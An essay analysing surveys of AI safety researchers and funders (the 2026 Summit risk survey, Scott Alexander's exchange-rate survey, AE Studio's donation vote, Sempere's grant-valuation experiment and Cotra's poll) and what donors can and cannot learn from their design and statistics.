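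For a donor, the order of the categories is more informative than whether a mean is above or below zero. In the example, the next dollar does more good in human takeover whether the total budget is fixed or growing. But the order can also mislead. About $41 million of the extra $50 million in the growing budget would go to misalignment, so a respondent who thinks in dollars could rate misalignment higher, while one who thinks in percentages would rate human takeover higher.

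### What budget surveys have found about wording

Pollsters who ask about government spending have the same problem. People can say they want more for both schools and hospitals when the question doesn't mention the cost. In *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale argue that the survey is at fault for giving people no reason to choose, and that their answers are not irrational.

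Something similar may have happened among AI safety experts. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, respondents on average agreed with each of the 50 statements, and 98% agreed somewhat or strongly with several of them, including dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party audits. The list may simply have contained good ideas, but a company with time for only ten of them couldn't tell from the answers which to do first.

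It is less clear how much the wording changes people's priorities. *Public Preferences for Government Spending Priorities* (Hayo and Neumeier, 2014) reports a survey of about 2,000 Germans in early 2013. Interviewers asked which of six areas the government should spend more or less on, and anyone who wanted an increase had to choose whether to pay for it through taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. The interviewers then asked how the government should use €23 billion of unexpected tax revenue. The share of people who wanted more spending on any given area was about the same in both cases, but support for tax cuts rose from about 32% to more than half, and support for paying off debt rose from 42% to 54%.

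This is some evidence that the Summit's ranking of risks would stay the same if the question were clearer, but it is limited because the same people answered both versions in one interview and may have wanted to be consistent. The windfall was also limited, and respondents could name at most three uses for it, so they still had to choose between priorities in the second version.

The easiest improvement is to remind respondents about costs. The International Social Survey Programme, whose question Econlib quotes, tells them that "much more" spending might require a tax increase. Barnes and colleagues went further by asking people to choose between the existing British budget and a package of exactly offsetting changes to three areas of it, and sometimes to the tax level. Varying the packages at random let the researchers estimate preferences across the whole budget without asking anyone to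 draw one up.

The Summit's organisers could adapt this method by asking attendees whether they would move $20 million a year from misalignment to human takeover, or how they would divide a new $20 million between the two. The second question matches a donor's decision. Her grant doesn't take money from existing projects, but whatever she gives to one area she can't give to the other.

### Who was in the room

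The same commenter's more serious objection was that CEA had selected attendees partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas. He associated these ideas with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation and Trajan House, and guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list also included widely read memos by prominent people in the cluster, which urged more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. He thought that polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders would mostly amplify voices that were already prominent.

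An organiser accepted that the guest list was selective, and thought it should be for an event about existential risk. He also confirmed that some talks and popular memos stressed human takeover and that some people had read the memos before answering the survey, but he doubted this had mattered much. The organisers soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and memos calling for more emphasis on risks from aligned AI, such as concentration of power, did very well. He had heard disagreements about resources before he wrote the survey, and he thought many people had probably answered it before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data.

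The votes don't show whether the memos influenced the survey answers, because attendees may have voted for these memos after being persuaded by them or because they already agreed. The dates of the replies would be better evidence. If the people who answered before the memos appeared also averaged about +0.78 on human takeover, the memos can't have produced the result. The report also lists the neglect of risks from aligned AI as a point of broad consensus, but that part summarises the attendees' own memos, so it doesn't independently confirm the survey.

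Selection is harder to answer, because early replies come from the same guest list as late ones. A donor can at least work out how different everyone else would have to be. Taking the commenter's guess of 30% and treating the 59 as typical of their cluster, the mean for the whole field is

0.3 × (Summit mean) + 0.7 × (mean of everyone else)

The overall mean for human takeover would fall below zero only if everyone else averaged less than −0.33, meaning that they favoured shrinking this work. The mean for misaligned AI would rise above zero if everyone else averaged just +0.06. The support for more work on human takeover is therefore fairly robust, unlike the lean against more work on misaligned AI.

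Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the cluster, including the circles around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the Summit. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected the Summit to do moderately well on that.

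He also worried that the survey averaged a few real thought leaders with many less senior people, which could hide differences between the two groups. If ten leaders averaged zero on human takeover and the other 49 attendees averaged +0.94, the overall mean would still be +0.78. A donor should not necessarily prefer the leaders' answers, since people who run small organisations may know more about what money could achieve there. Publishing the two groups' answers separately would let her decide.

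*Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes how CEA chose about 160 people for the first Summit. A committee of eight advisers picked some of them, partly for how helpful they might be to other attendees, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. The post says the event was not an attempt to gather the people doing the highest-value work. CEA may have chosen attendees differently in 2026, but a guest list designed for good conversations is an odd sampling frame for a survey of expert opinion.

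### The survey of AI safety experts in 2023

The earlier survey was instead meant to inform attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum about AI safety. CEA held the forum in September 2023 for people who build the effective altruism community, and *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* says it was not meant for leading figures in other kinds of work. Justen, Base and Li, who worked for CEA, wrote to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Nineteen replied (35%). Eight worked only on technical questions, eight only on governance and three on both. The organisers warned that the answers reflected the views of experts well known to experienced CEA staff, and that respondents had filled in the survey quickly.

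One question asked whether respondents wanted more or less outreach to various groups "on the margin". The organisers asked them to answer "much more" for at most about four groups. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Respondents who worked on governance put current policymakers second. In a footnote to the results, Justen and colleagues explained that "less" was supposed to mean the effort would be more useful elsewhere, but that some people might have thought it meant the outreach was harmful. The Summit's question three years later had a similar ambiguity.

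A reader pointed out that the ranking didn't show whether there were jobs for these people. The organisations might have expected to hire ten information security experts between them, or they might have thought the work important but wanted someone else to pay for it. The second case is more interesting to a donor because it would mean the work lacked money as well as people.

The experts also said what share of the effective altruism community's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, assuming it was getting 30%. This question does involve a fixed total. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 100%. One respondent, who wasn't very excited about how the field was using additional resources, suggested 25% but added that the figure should perhaps be above 30% if better uses existed.

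The forum's invitees said how the same community should divide its resources among six goals over five years. On average, the 38 who answered gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI. Some said they couldn't estimate good percentages without knowing the current ones, and others said money and people should be divided in different proportions.

The experts mostly answered open questions about field-building and infrastructure, and they did not rate each other's suggestions. Justen and colleagues called the result a brainstorm. The suggestions included outreach to senior professionals, a journal, office spaces, more capacity for evaluations and audits, and concrete policy proposals. Complaints ranged from slow progress on evaluations to "too much funding".

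About eight of the 19 thought the field should pace itself because its opportunities would last five to ten years, while a similar number thought the coming months or the next year or two were especially important. Some of the reasons for hurrying, such as the UK's AI summit and the US election, have passed. The survey is too old and too small to guide a grant today. CEA and its partners continued to ask about the need for talent. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, report responses from 25 attendees of the following year's forum. They also approached other organisations linked to effective altruism but received only seven replies.

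The shortage of suitable people appears to have lasted. According to the 2026 report, Summit attendees broadly agreed in their memos that talent, not funding, was the main constraint on AI safety. This makes the results harder for donors to interpret, because the survey asked about "resources", which covers both. An attendee who wanted much more work on human takeover may have wanted experienced people to move into it, which more money won't achieve if there is nobody to hire. One attendee favoured programmes for experienced people who could start and lead organisations over programmes for beginners. They thought most of the beginner programmes served as internships for AI companies.

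## Asking how much one kind of work is worth in units of another

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a respondent considers equal to one unit of another. It shows whether someone who rates policy work above technical research thinks it is worth twice as much or fifty times as much, which the rating alone does not show. Scott Alexander collected exchange rates from readers of his blog and published the results in August 2024.

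He recruited respondents through *Open Thread 343*, a weekly discussion post, where he explained that he was making AI safety grants and wanted to know how other people valued different parts of the field. Anyone with "experience/familiarity" with AI grantmaking, alignment or policy could take the 15-minute survey, so some respondents may have known the field mainly from reading about it. He removed 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly because they failed an opening question that checked whether they understood the task.

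*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* explains that Alexander used a researcher as the unit instead of a dollar because respondents might manage very different amounts of money. In the median answers, $1 million for a smart grantmaker with the right values was worth the same as eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

The other values below follow from ratios that readers worked out from his medians.

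| Good | Value in researchers | Value in money |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $87,500 |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 | $125,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| Big AI company's attitude to safety, 5 percentage points better | 20 | $2.5 million |
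| US AI policy, 5 percentage points better | 65 | $8.1 million |

The last row equals 13 academics at five researchers each, which makes 65 researchers, and 65 × $125,000 is about $8.1 million.

### From exchange rates to a grant

Exchange rates have no upper limit, so they can show differences that a rating scale would hide, such as the factor of 93 between the first and last goods in the table. The donor can also combine them with costs, which she can often find out more easily than respondents can.

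For a donor who accepts the medians, the right-hand column gives break-even prices. If she can create a good for less than its break-even price, she does better to create it than to give the money to the grantmaker. Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per fellow and half the fellows would have become AI journalists anyway, so each extra journalist costs $100,000, while endowing one extra academic costs $800,000. The journalist is worth 1.5 times its cost and the academic only about 0.8 times, so she should fund the fellowship, even though an academic is worth four journalists.

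The break-even prices depend on the grantmaker's skill. A donor who knows no such grantmaker, and whose own choices would do half as much good per dollar, should be willing to pay twice as much for everything in the table. Alexander later commented that good grantmaking may not be so hard. He pointed to SFF, a fund that hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded.

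### Why the medians can't be chained

According to one reader, the results imply that mass protests would improve US policy by 0.06%, about as much as one typical policy person, and that one extraordinary technical researcher would be worth one and two-thirds new organisations. The reader thought a couple of the implications sounded "super wrong" but wouldn't say which.

Such comparisons divide one median by another, and the result may be far from what respondents believe. Take three invented respondents:

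| | Academic, in researchers | US policy change, in researchers | US policy change, in academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 65 | 65 |
| Cleo | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 65 | 4 |

The first two medians match the survey's, and dividing them gives a value of 65 / 5 = 13 academics for the policy change. But the median of these three people's own values for it is 4 academics. Multiplying that median by the 5 researchers per academic gives 4 × 5 = 20 researchers for the policy change, instead of 65.

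If Ann and Cleo swap their answers about policy, so that Ann says 200 and Cleo says 10, the medians measured in researchers are still 5 and 65. But the three ratios become 40, 65 and 0.2, with a median of 40. The same two published medians are therefore compatible with a typical view of either 4 or 40 academics, depending on who gave which answers.

Asking about every pair of goods directly would reveal the problem. Suppose three people value goods A, B and C at 4, 2 and 1, at 1, 4 and 2, and at 2, 1 and 4. Each person's values are consistent, but by the median ratios A is worth two of B, B is worth two of C, and C is worth two of A, which makes A worth eight times itself. When a survey uses a single base unit, as Alexander's did, the published figures are always consistent with each other, but only because they are all ratios of the same list of medians.

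Converting researchers into dollars mostly avoids the problem, because it only takes the reciprocal of one answer. If the median respondent thinks $1 million is worth eight researchers, the median value of a researcher is $125,000. The $8.1 million figure for US policy is still affected, because it combines answers to two questions.

Alexander published the answers without names, so a donor who wants to compare academics with policy can calculate each respondent's ratio and take the median. Geometric means are another solution, because they do multiply consistently. In the example, the geometric mean (the cube root of the three ratios multiplied together) is about 8 academics before and after the swap. However, one extreme answer can change a geometric mean a lot, and the mean has no sensible value if a respondent thinks a good is worthless or harmful, as some may think of protests.

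### What respondents had in mind

The largest good in the table is also one of the vaguest. Alexander asked respondents to imagine the range of AI policies the US might adopt, judged by their own idea of a good outcome, with its centre moved from the 50th percentile to the 55th. On a bell curve, that is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The shift is worth about 1.3 percentage points to a respondent who thinks one standard deviation of policy changes the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, but 0.13 points to one who thinks it changes the risk by 1 point. Their answers could therefore differ tenfold even if they agreed completely about researchers.

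One reader took the 5% to mean an improvement on the government's current competence at dealing with existential risk. The reader thought that competence was close to zero, and so believed 32.5 good video explainers would easily achieve the improvement. After seeing the definition, the reader still leaned towards the explainers, seeing little difference between policies in that part of the range.

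The period of work being compared was also unclear. Readers asked whether "an academic" meant one year of an academic's work or a whole career, and whether the category included doctoral students. If respondents compared ten years of an academic's work with one year of a researcher's, a value of five would mean that the academic does half as much good per year as the researcher.

The descriptions of people caused similar problems. One reader thought the description of an extraordinary technical researcher covered people whose impact differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The same reader complained that neither of the survey's two policy categories was comparable to a typical technical researcher, who usually has about five years of research and work experience. People in one category were badly underqualified by comparison, and people in the other were badly overqualified. This reader would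 have traded more than ten typical policy people for one who had worked in government long enough to understand it, even without special connections. The low value of 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that policy careers are worth less than technical ones.

Alexander added two of the goods after some people had already answered, which creates a different problem. One was the improvement in a big company's attitude to safety, so its median comes only from later respondents. The median for US policy includes early respondents too, so part of the ratio of 3.25 between the two medians may reflect a difference between early and later respondents. Anyone using the raw data can avoid this by including only people who put a value on both of the goods being compared.

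Alexander warned that the figure of $125,000 came from a wide range of estimates and that there were reasons not to trust it. He rounded it to $100,000 for the money columns in his results. If two-thirds of the answers lay within a factor of ten of the median and the 50 respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the median would run from about $56,000 to $280,000. The respondents were volunteers from one blog's readership, so the real uncertainty is greater. Many of them said they were very unsure or that the questions needed further assumptions, and Alexander recommended the results only as "a very rough starting point".

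However, a reader who analysed the data without the two late additions found three groups of goods that respondents tended to value together: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Someone who valued one policy good highly, for example, usually valued the others highly too. The shared unit alone can't explain this pattern, because a respondent who thinks little of typical researchers would give high numbers to everything else, which would produce one group instead of three. The reader found this reassuring evidence that the answers meant something, but pointed out that it doesn't show the values are right.

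### The price of one more trainee

Alexander's unit was a typical graduate of a programme like MATS. A reader who wrote about MATS as "we" said $100,000 was roughly four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which implies a cost of about $20,000 to $25,000 per person.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. At that price, $1 million would pay for 40 to 50 extra places, yet the median respondent valued $1 million in a good grantmaker's hands at only eight researchers. The grantmaker could apparently do five times better by giving it all to MATS. Respondents may not have known the price. If they did, either an extra trainee must be worth much less than a typical one, or producing a researcher must cost much more than a place on the programme.

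Another reader raised the last two possibilities. The marginal trainee, whom MATS would admit only if it had more money, is likely to be worse than the median one. Most trainees have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading or taking part in community programmes before they apply, and someone has to pay for those programmes. This reader thought MATS probably should get more money, but that the comparison didn't prove it.

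The return on an extra place, compared with giving the same money to the grantmaker, is

(value of the marginal trainee relative to a typical one × $100,000) / (cost of the place + other costs)

This ratio is 4 if the marginal trainee is as good as the typical one and the only cost is $25,000 for a place. If the marginal trainee is half as good and other organisations spend another $25,000 preparing each successful applicant, the ratio falls to 1, and MATS is no better than the grantmaker's usual choices. It halves again, to 0.5, if half of the extra trainees would have become safety researchers without the programme.

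The MATS commenter doubted that the marginal trainee was much worse. Mentors choose trainees by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, so a larger budget often pays for another mentor and that mentor's first choice, rather than for the next person on a single ranked list. The staff also found it hard to predict who would do good work. The sixth cohort was the largest up to then, and mentors said it was the most skilled. The other reader asked why MATS wouldn't drop its weakest trainees if it had less money, and suspected that a bigger programme would put off the best applicants.

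The point about mentors is good. The sixth cohort is weaker evidence, because more good people may have applied that year. If so, a smaller cohort might have been even better. But the two readers' disagreement matters less than it seems. The MATS commenter would have lowered the claim to three to four times the cost if the marginal trainee were worth less than 80% of a typical one. Even a marginal trainee worth 25% of a typical one would justify a $25,000 place. A donor considering MATS should find out what a place costs now, what others spend on preparing applicants, and how many trainees would have entered the field anyway.

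### Whether the answers undervalue government

The most forceful objection came from a reader who admitted to being biased. The reader pointed out that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, controls many of the hardware inputs, and has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. The reader found it extremely implausible that improving the government's AI policy by five points was worth only 13 academics or $8.1 million, and thought the respondents massively overrated the alignment community.

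Alexander tried separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, and also weighting people by their experience and how much he trusted them. Neither changed the answers enough to interest him, so the result doesn't seem to come from having too many technical people in the sample. But with 50 respondents the groups were small, and people who work on policy and read his blog may differ from others in government.

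Respondents may also have neglected how much work of each kind was already being done. Another reader was surprised that they rated an AI think tank at the United Nations so far below one in the US. The UN think tank would be the first of its kind, while many US think tanks had already begun spending a lot of time on AI.

Alexander mostly agreed that the value for US policy looked too low, but suggested it could be right. The best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by as much as respondents had judged equal to that sum. Another reader asked how the think tanks were influential, and Alexander's argument depends on the answer.

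Even if the think tanks are that influential, the defence applies only to the comparison with money. Alexander wasn't sure how it fitted with the answers about technical and policy work. If the critic is right that the policy change is worth 1,000 researchers, and Alexander is right that $8.1 million would buy it, then $1 million is worth about 123 researchers instead of eight. Each researcher would be worth about $8,100, so a MATS place at $20,000 would cost more than twice what it is worth. A donor who believed both claims should give to the think tanks instead.

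## Surveys that ask about named organisations and grants

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which AI safety researchers rate the field's nonprofits by name on a common scale. Partial substitutes include an AE Studio survey that offered respondents a list of charities and an experiment in which six people valued nine grants.

### Why researchers rarely rate each other's organisations

AI safety is a small field, and researchers often have ties to the organisations they rate. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* lists Nick Fitz in a senior position at Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. He had long been a central funder of many safety organisations, and other people appeared at several organisations for the same reason. An employee of one of these four organisations who criticised another would be criticising a project that one of her own leaders helps to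 run.

Organisers also worry about hurting organisations that score badly. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people in its field what had influenced them, including specific organisations. Eli Rose, who designed the survey with Claire Zabel, guesses that it took the typical respondent three hours. The public report lists only the ten highest scorers on each measure. Open Philanthropy feared that low scores would leave a worse impression than the evidence supported, because readers wouldn't know when each organisation's programmes had been most active. This concern is fair, but the cutoff means donors can't tell whether an unlisted organisation came eleventh or last.

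According to Rose, leaders of several organisations in the survey, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, advised on its design. They know which questions make sense, but they also have an interest in measures that suit them. Nothing suggests that they skewed the survey in their own favour.

Researchers know some organisations much better than others, so surveys that count mentions record more praise and more blame for well-known organisations, and little of either for obscure ones. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 37% of effective altruists named the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, among the things that had most increased their ability to do good. The charity was also the second most common negative influence, at 10%. Personal contacts came first on both lists. Rethink Priorities thinks this is probably because more people had come across them.

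Excluding raters with ties to an organisation would remove their bias, but it could leave a small organisation with very few raters. Suppose people rate any organisation they have worked for one point too high. A large organisation with 50 raters, 5 of them insiders, gains 0.1 points on average. A small one with 5 raters, 3 of them insiders, gains 0.6, but without the insiders it has only two raters, probably the two who know it least. A survey organiser could instead ask respondents about their ties and publish each mean with and without the insiders. Bias from rivals is harder to deal with, since two groups that apply to the same funder may have no formal connection.

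GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* scores named projects, including a training scheme and a podcast. Alignment Jam has 476 points and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in 21st place, has 96. The evaluators' comments may be more useful than the scores. One evaluator had attended an AI safety "unconference" at a major machine learning conference and found it very valuable for meeting people already in the field, but not for recruiting anyone new. A donor can use that comment to decide whether the event serves the purpose she wants to fund.

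### Where 93 researchers sent $40

The closest thing to a vote on organisations is a by-product of AE Studio's alignment survey. Each eligible respondent could direct $40 to one organisation from a list, and 93 did so.

| Organisation | What it does | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Runs team research projects, mostly for newcomers | 37 | 40% |
| MATS | Pairs new researchers with mentors | 26 | 28% |
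| FAR AI | Research | 11 | 12% |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Research and building up the field | 8 | 9% |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Research at the University of Oxford | 6 | 6% |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps people start safety organisations | 5 | 5% |

Respondents could help one organisation only by passing over the others, so their task was closer to a donor's decision than a rating is. But at least three things besides merit could have produced the order.

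The published results include only organisations that somebody picked, so a missing organisation may have been unpopular, or AE Studio may never have offered it as an option. Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do, each employed at least one respondent, yet neither appears. Their absence is striking only if they were on the list. A list can also split votes between similar organisations, but that doesn't explain the result here, because FAR AI, CAIS and FHI together received 25 votes, one fewer than MATS.

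Loyalty might also explain AI Safety Camp's lead. One respondent said they had heard about the survey through the camp's Slack channel, when the camp's funding was in doubt, and had filled it in largely for the $40. They also weren't sure they had done enough alignment research to count as a researcher. The company replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp. If all seven chose it, removing their votes would leave the camp with 30, still ahead of MATS. But removing 12 of the camp's votes would put MATS first, and former participants or readers of the Slack channel may not have described themselves as involved.

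Respondents may also have chosen the camp because it needed the money. It had said publicly that it was short of funds, and the company suggested this as an explanation. Votes cast for this reason would be more useful to a donor, because a respondent who considered MATS the better programme could still have thought that $40 would achieve more at the camp. But nobody can tell these votes from votes cast out of loyalty. Asking respondents why they chose the organisation and whether they had ties to it would have helped a great deal.

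The choices are also old. AE Studio's results post implies that the surveys began in April 2024, but *Survey for alignment researchers!*, its call for respondents, says the company stopped donating for new responses on 9 March. FHI closed in April 2024, weeks after six people had directed money to it.

### How an average rating and a total reward different things

Daniel Filan, who makes the AI safety podcast AXRP, ran a survey in 2022 on how useful people had found 24 resources for learning about alignment, including books, courses and AI Safety Camp. Respondents rated the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Filan had other people promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't realise it was his, which might have changed how they rated AXRP.

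He ranked the resources by average rating and by total usefulness, which is the average rating multiplied by the number of raters. Dividing total usefulness by the average rating gives the approximate number of raters.

| Resource | Average rating | Total | Approximate number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.6 | 167 | 64 |
| *Superintelligence* (book) | 2.6 | 166 | 64 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 107 | 35 |
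| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 85 or less | 25 or fewer |

The camp had the highest average but didn't make the top six by total. The total is a sensible measure for podcasts, since one that helps 64 people a little may do more good than one that helps 20 people a lot. The total makes much less sense for a research organisation, whose work can reduce risk even if few other researchers have heard of it.

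Say that 60 of 100 researchers know organisation A and rate it 2.5 on average, while 15 know organisation B and rate it 3.8. The totals are

A: 60 × 2.5 = 150

B: 15 × 3.8 = 57

If publicity made A known to the other 40 researchers and they rated it the same, its total would rise to 250 without any change in its work.

Asking everyone to name a single favourite creates the same problem in a less obvious way. Suppose the 15 people who know B also know A, and all prefer B. A still wins by 45 votes to 15, even though everyone who could compare the two chose B. Something similar may have happened with AE Studio's donations, because AI Safety Camp and MATS work with many new researchers and would have been known to many respondents.

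Averages have weaknesses too. People who spend half an hour or more on a programme usually expected to like it, and a programme like AI Safety Camp also selects its participants. Among people paid to do alignment research, the camp again had the highest average, 3.7, but its total score was 19 or less, so at most about five of them rated it. For organisations, it would be better to ask people who know two of them to compare the two directly. The organiser should also publish how many such people there were.

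A single rating may not show whom an organisation is useful to. On a scale of 0 to 4, paid alignment researchers put their likelihood of recommending AXRP to colleagues at 3.3, but to people trying to enter the field at 1.9. An organisation that both trains beginners and publishes research could get two ratings that are just as far apart.

### Six people value nine grants

Filan was also one of six researchers who took part in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere asked them to value the nine grants of more than $10,000 that the foundation made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. The grants included $100,000 for AI Impacts and $1,145,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who knew something about AI safety.

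He asked for the value of each grant, given what had happened since, and not the value of the project it paid for, because some projects could have found money elsewhere. Dividing that value by the size of the grant gives its good per dollar. This is close to marginal usefulness, though for money already spent. The experiment had four steps, though one participant skipped the second and third and another only read the notes of the discussion:

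1. Compare the grants in pairs, using an app that turned the comparisons into a single scale. Participants could give ranges, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable".
2. Sort the grants into groups, compare each with a reference grant in its group, and compare the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.
3. Look at both sets of results and give a best guess.
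4. Discuss the grants with the others for an hour, then divide about 100 units of value among them.

In the first two steps, the two 90% ranges that a person gave for the same grant often didn't overlap, as if they had said 10 to 100 in one step and 500 to 1,000 in the other. If careful people contradict themselves this much within an hour, a donor shouldn't put much weight on a single quick estimate, even if it looks precise.

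Sempere thought the ranges were too narrow, with many spanning only a factor of ten. This may be partly because he didn't make clear whether he wanted expected values. If a grant has a 20% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is 20. One participant might write a narrow range around 20, while another, thinking of the possible outcomes, might write 0 to 100.

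Many participants assigned most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others. Before the discussion, one participant assigned 71% of the total value to a $429,770 grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, which supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The next grant got 21.2%, and the other seven shared the remaining 7.8%. Those seven cost a total of about $3.6 million, so by this estimate the Oxford grant did about 75 times as much good per dollar.

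After the discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, and Sempere describes the final estimates as fairly concordant. Overlap is a weak test of agreement, though, because a very wide range overlaps with almost anything. For one grant, the widest range ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The other five were much narrower, and all six shared only the values from 48 to 54. One participant, whose range was −16 to 54, thought the grant might have done harm and was very unlikely to be worth more than 54, while another, whose range was 48 to 90, thought it very unlikely to be worth less than 48.

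The discussion may have brought the estimates closer together because participants learned from each other or because some deferred to the others. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggests having a separate group value the same grants independently. The method also changed between the rounds, from comparing pairs to dividing up units, so the discussion may not explain all of the convergence.

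The participants had also all read a briefing by Sempere that contained some of his own opinions. He wasn't very worried about this, since he thought people could reasonably start from an opinion if it was accurate. A reader objected that Sempere would think so, because the opinions were his. The reader is right that Sempere's view is no reassurance, and a shared briefing could produce agreement before any discussion. Another reader noticed that one participant gave a fellowship programme a range of 250 to 320 but a median of 35.

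The whole exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of people's time for roughly $4 million of grants. Sempere thinks the method may suit quick evaluations and finding out where people disagree. For important decisions he recommends working out how a grant leads to less risk, and he gives GovAI as an example. He assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it then happens in Britain, a 90% chance that the developer is DeepMind, and an improvement of 5 percentage points in the chance of a good outcome thanks to GovAI. The reduction in risk is

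0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16%

Sempere gives 0.081%, exactly half of this, so he seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome as well. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52%. A reader thought the estimate too optimistic and pointed out that it leaves out what is probably GovAI's main contribution, bringing people into the field.

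These problems are serious, but readers can find them because the steps are written out, whereas they can't check the 71% for the Oxford grant in the same way.

### Asking whether a funding programme would do harm

In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked researchers whether one of its own plans would do more good than harm. Ajeya Cotra wanted to invite proposals for better ways to measure what large language models can do. She expected this to speed up AI development, for example by revealing commercial uses, but thought this harm was outweighed by the benefit of knowing how capable the models were and being able to tie precautions to their capabilities.

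She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which affects any group whose members can each act alone. If 20 funders consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A funder who asks the others first, and stops if most object, is much less likely to make this mistake.

Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from MIRI, and attached a page on the risks and benefits. Of the 30 who replied (64%), 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea.

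The high response rate and lopsided vote make the result unusually strong for this purpose. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have favoured it. A different list of people could have given a different answer, but only one respondent leaned negative, so a critic would have to argue that Cotra left out many opponents.

Open Philanthropy reports that 29 of the 30 respondents (97%) would not have voted to stop the plan. This includes four who had no idea and so didn't support it either. Respondents' first instincts were less favourable than their final votes, with 16 liking the plan and 11 (37%) feeling torn or finding the question complicated. Since 25 ended up positive, at least nine of them had not clearly liked the plan at first.

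The foundation went ahead and launched the plan as two separate requests for proposals. It had used the poll to check for widespread opposition, and the answers can't show much more than whether it existed. Cotra told respondents to ignore what else the money and staff time could have achieved. One enthusiastic respondent put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%.

The answers also depended on which projects would get the money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, leaned positive as long as the programme paid for small experiments costing less than $1 million. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training advanced models to act in many game environments. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the plan would help. He feared such tests would give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed dangerous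 abilities. These two comments are more useful than the vote to a donor considering one grant under the programme.

One commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the poll. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, began her email by saying what she wanted to do, and could see who gave which answer. The complaint is reasonable, because anyone hoping for a grant has a reason to be polite about the funder's plans, especially if they have no strong opinion. But politeness alone seems unlikely to have produced a vote of 25 to one. Most respondents (25 of 30) said their view was fairly or very independent, though people may not notice their own deference.

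Cotra disclosed another conflict of interest. She was married to Christiano, who headed the parent organisation of ARC Evals (now METR), and her email had cited ARC Evals' work as an example of what she wanted to fund. She therefore made the group ineligible to apply. This dealt with the conflict, but it also prevented the programme from funding one of the best-known teams doing such work, which shows how much a small field can lose through such exclusions.

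### A panel that grades companies from the same evidence

The researchers in these exercises relied mostly on what they happened to know. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead gives all its reviewers the same evidence. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute collected public documents and questionnaire answers on nine AI companies and organised them under 37 indicators. Seven named experts, whom it had selected partly for having no conflicts of interest, then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A as 4, a B as 3 and so on, and averaged them.

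Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead of 0.38 reflects agreement among the reviewers or high grades from just one or two of them. The lead also depends on which areas are included. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety, the area that matters most to many AI safety donors.

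Giving reviewers the same file makes up for their uneven knowledge only if the file is complete. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. Only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A donor who thinks such a ban would be a mistake would want to leave that indicator out.

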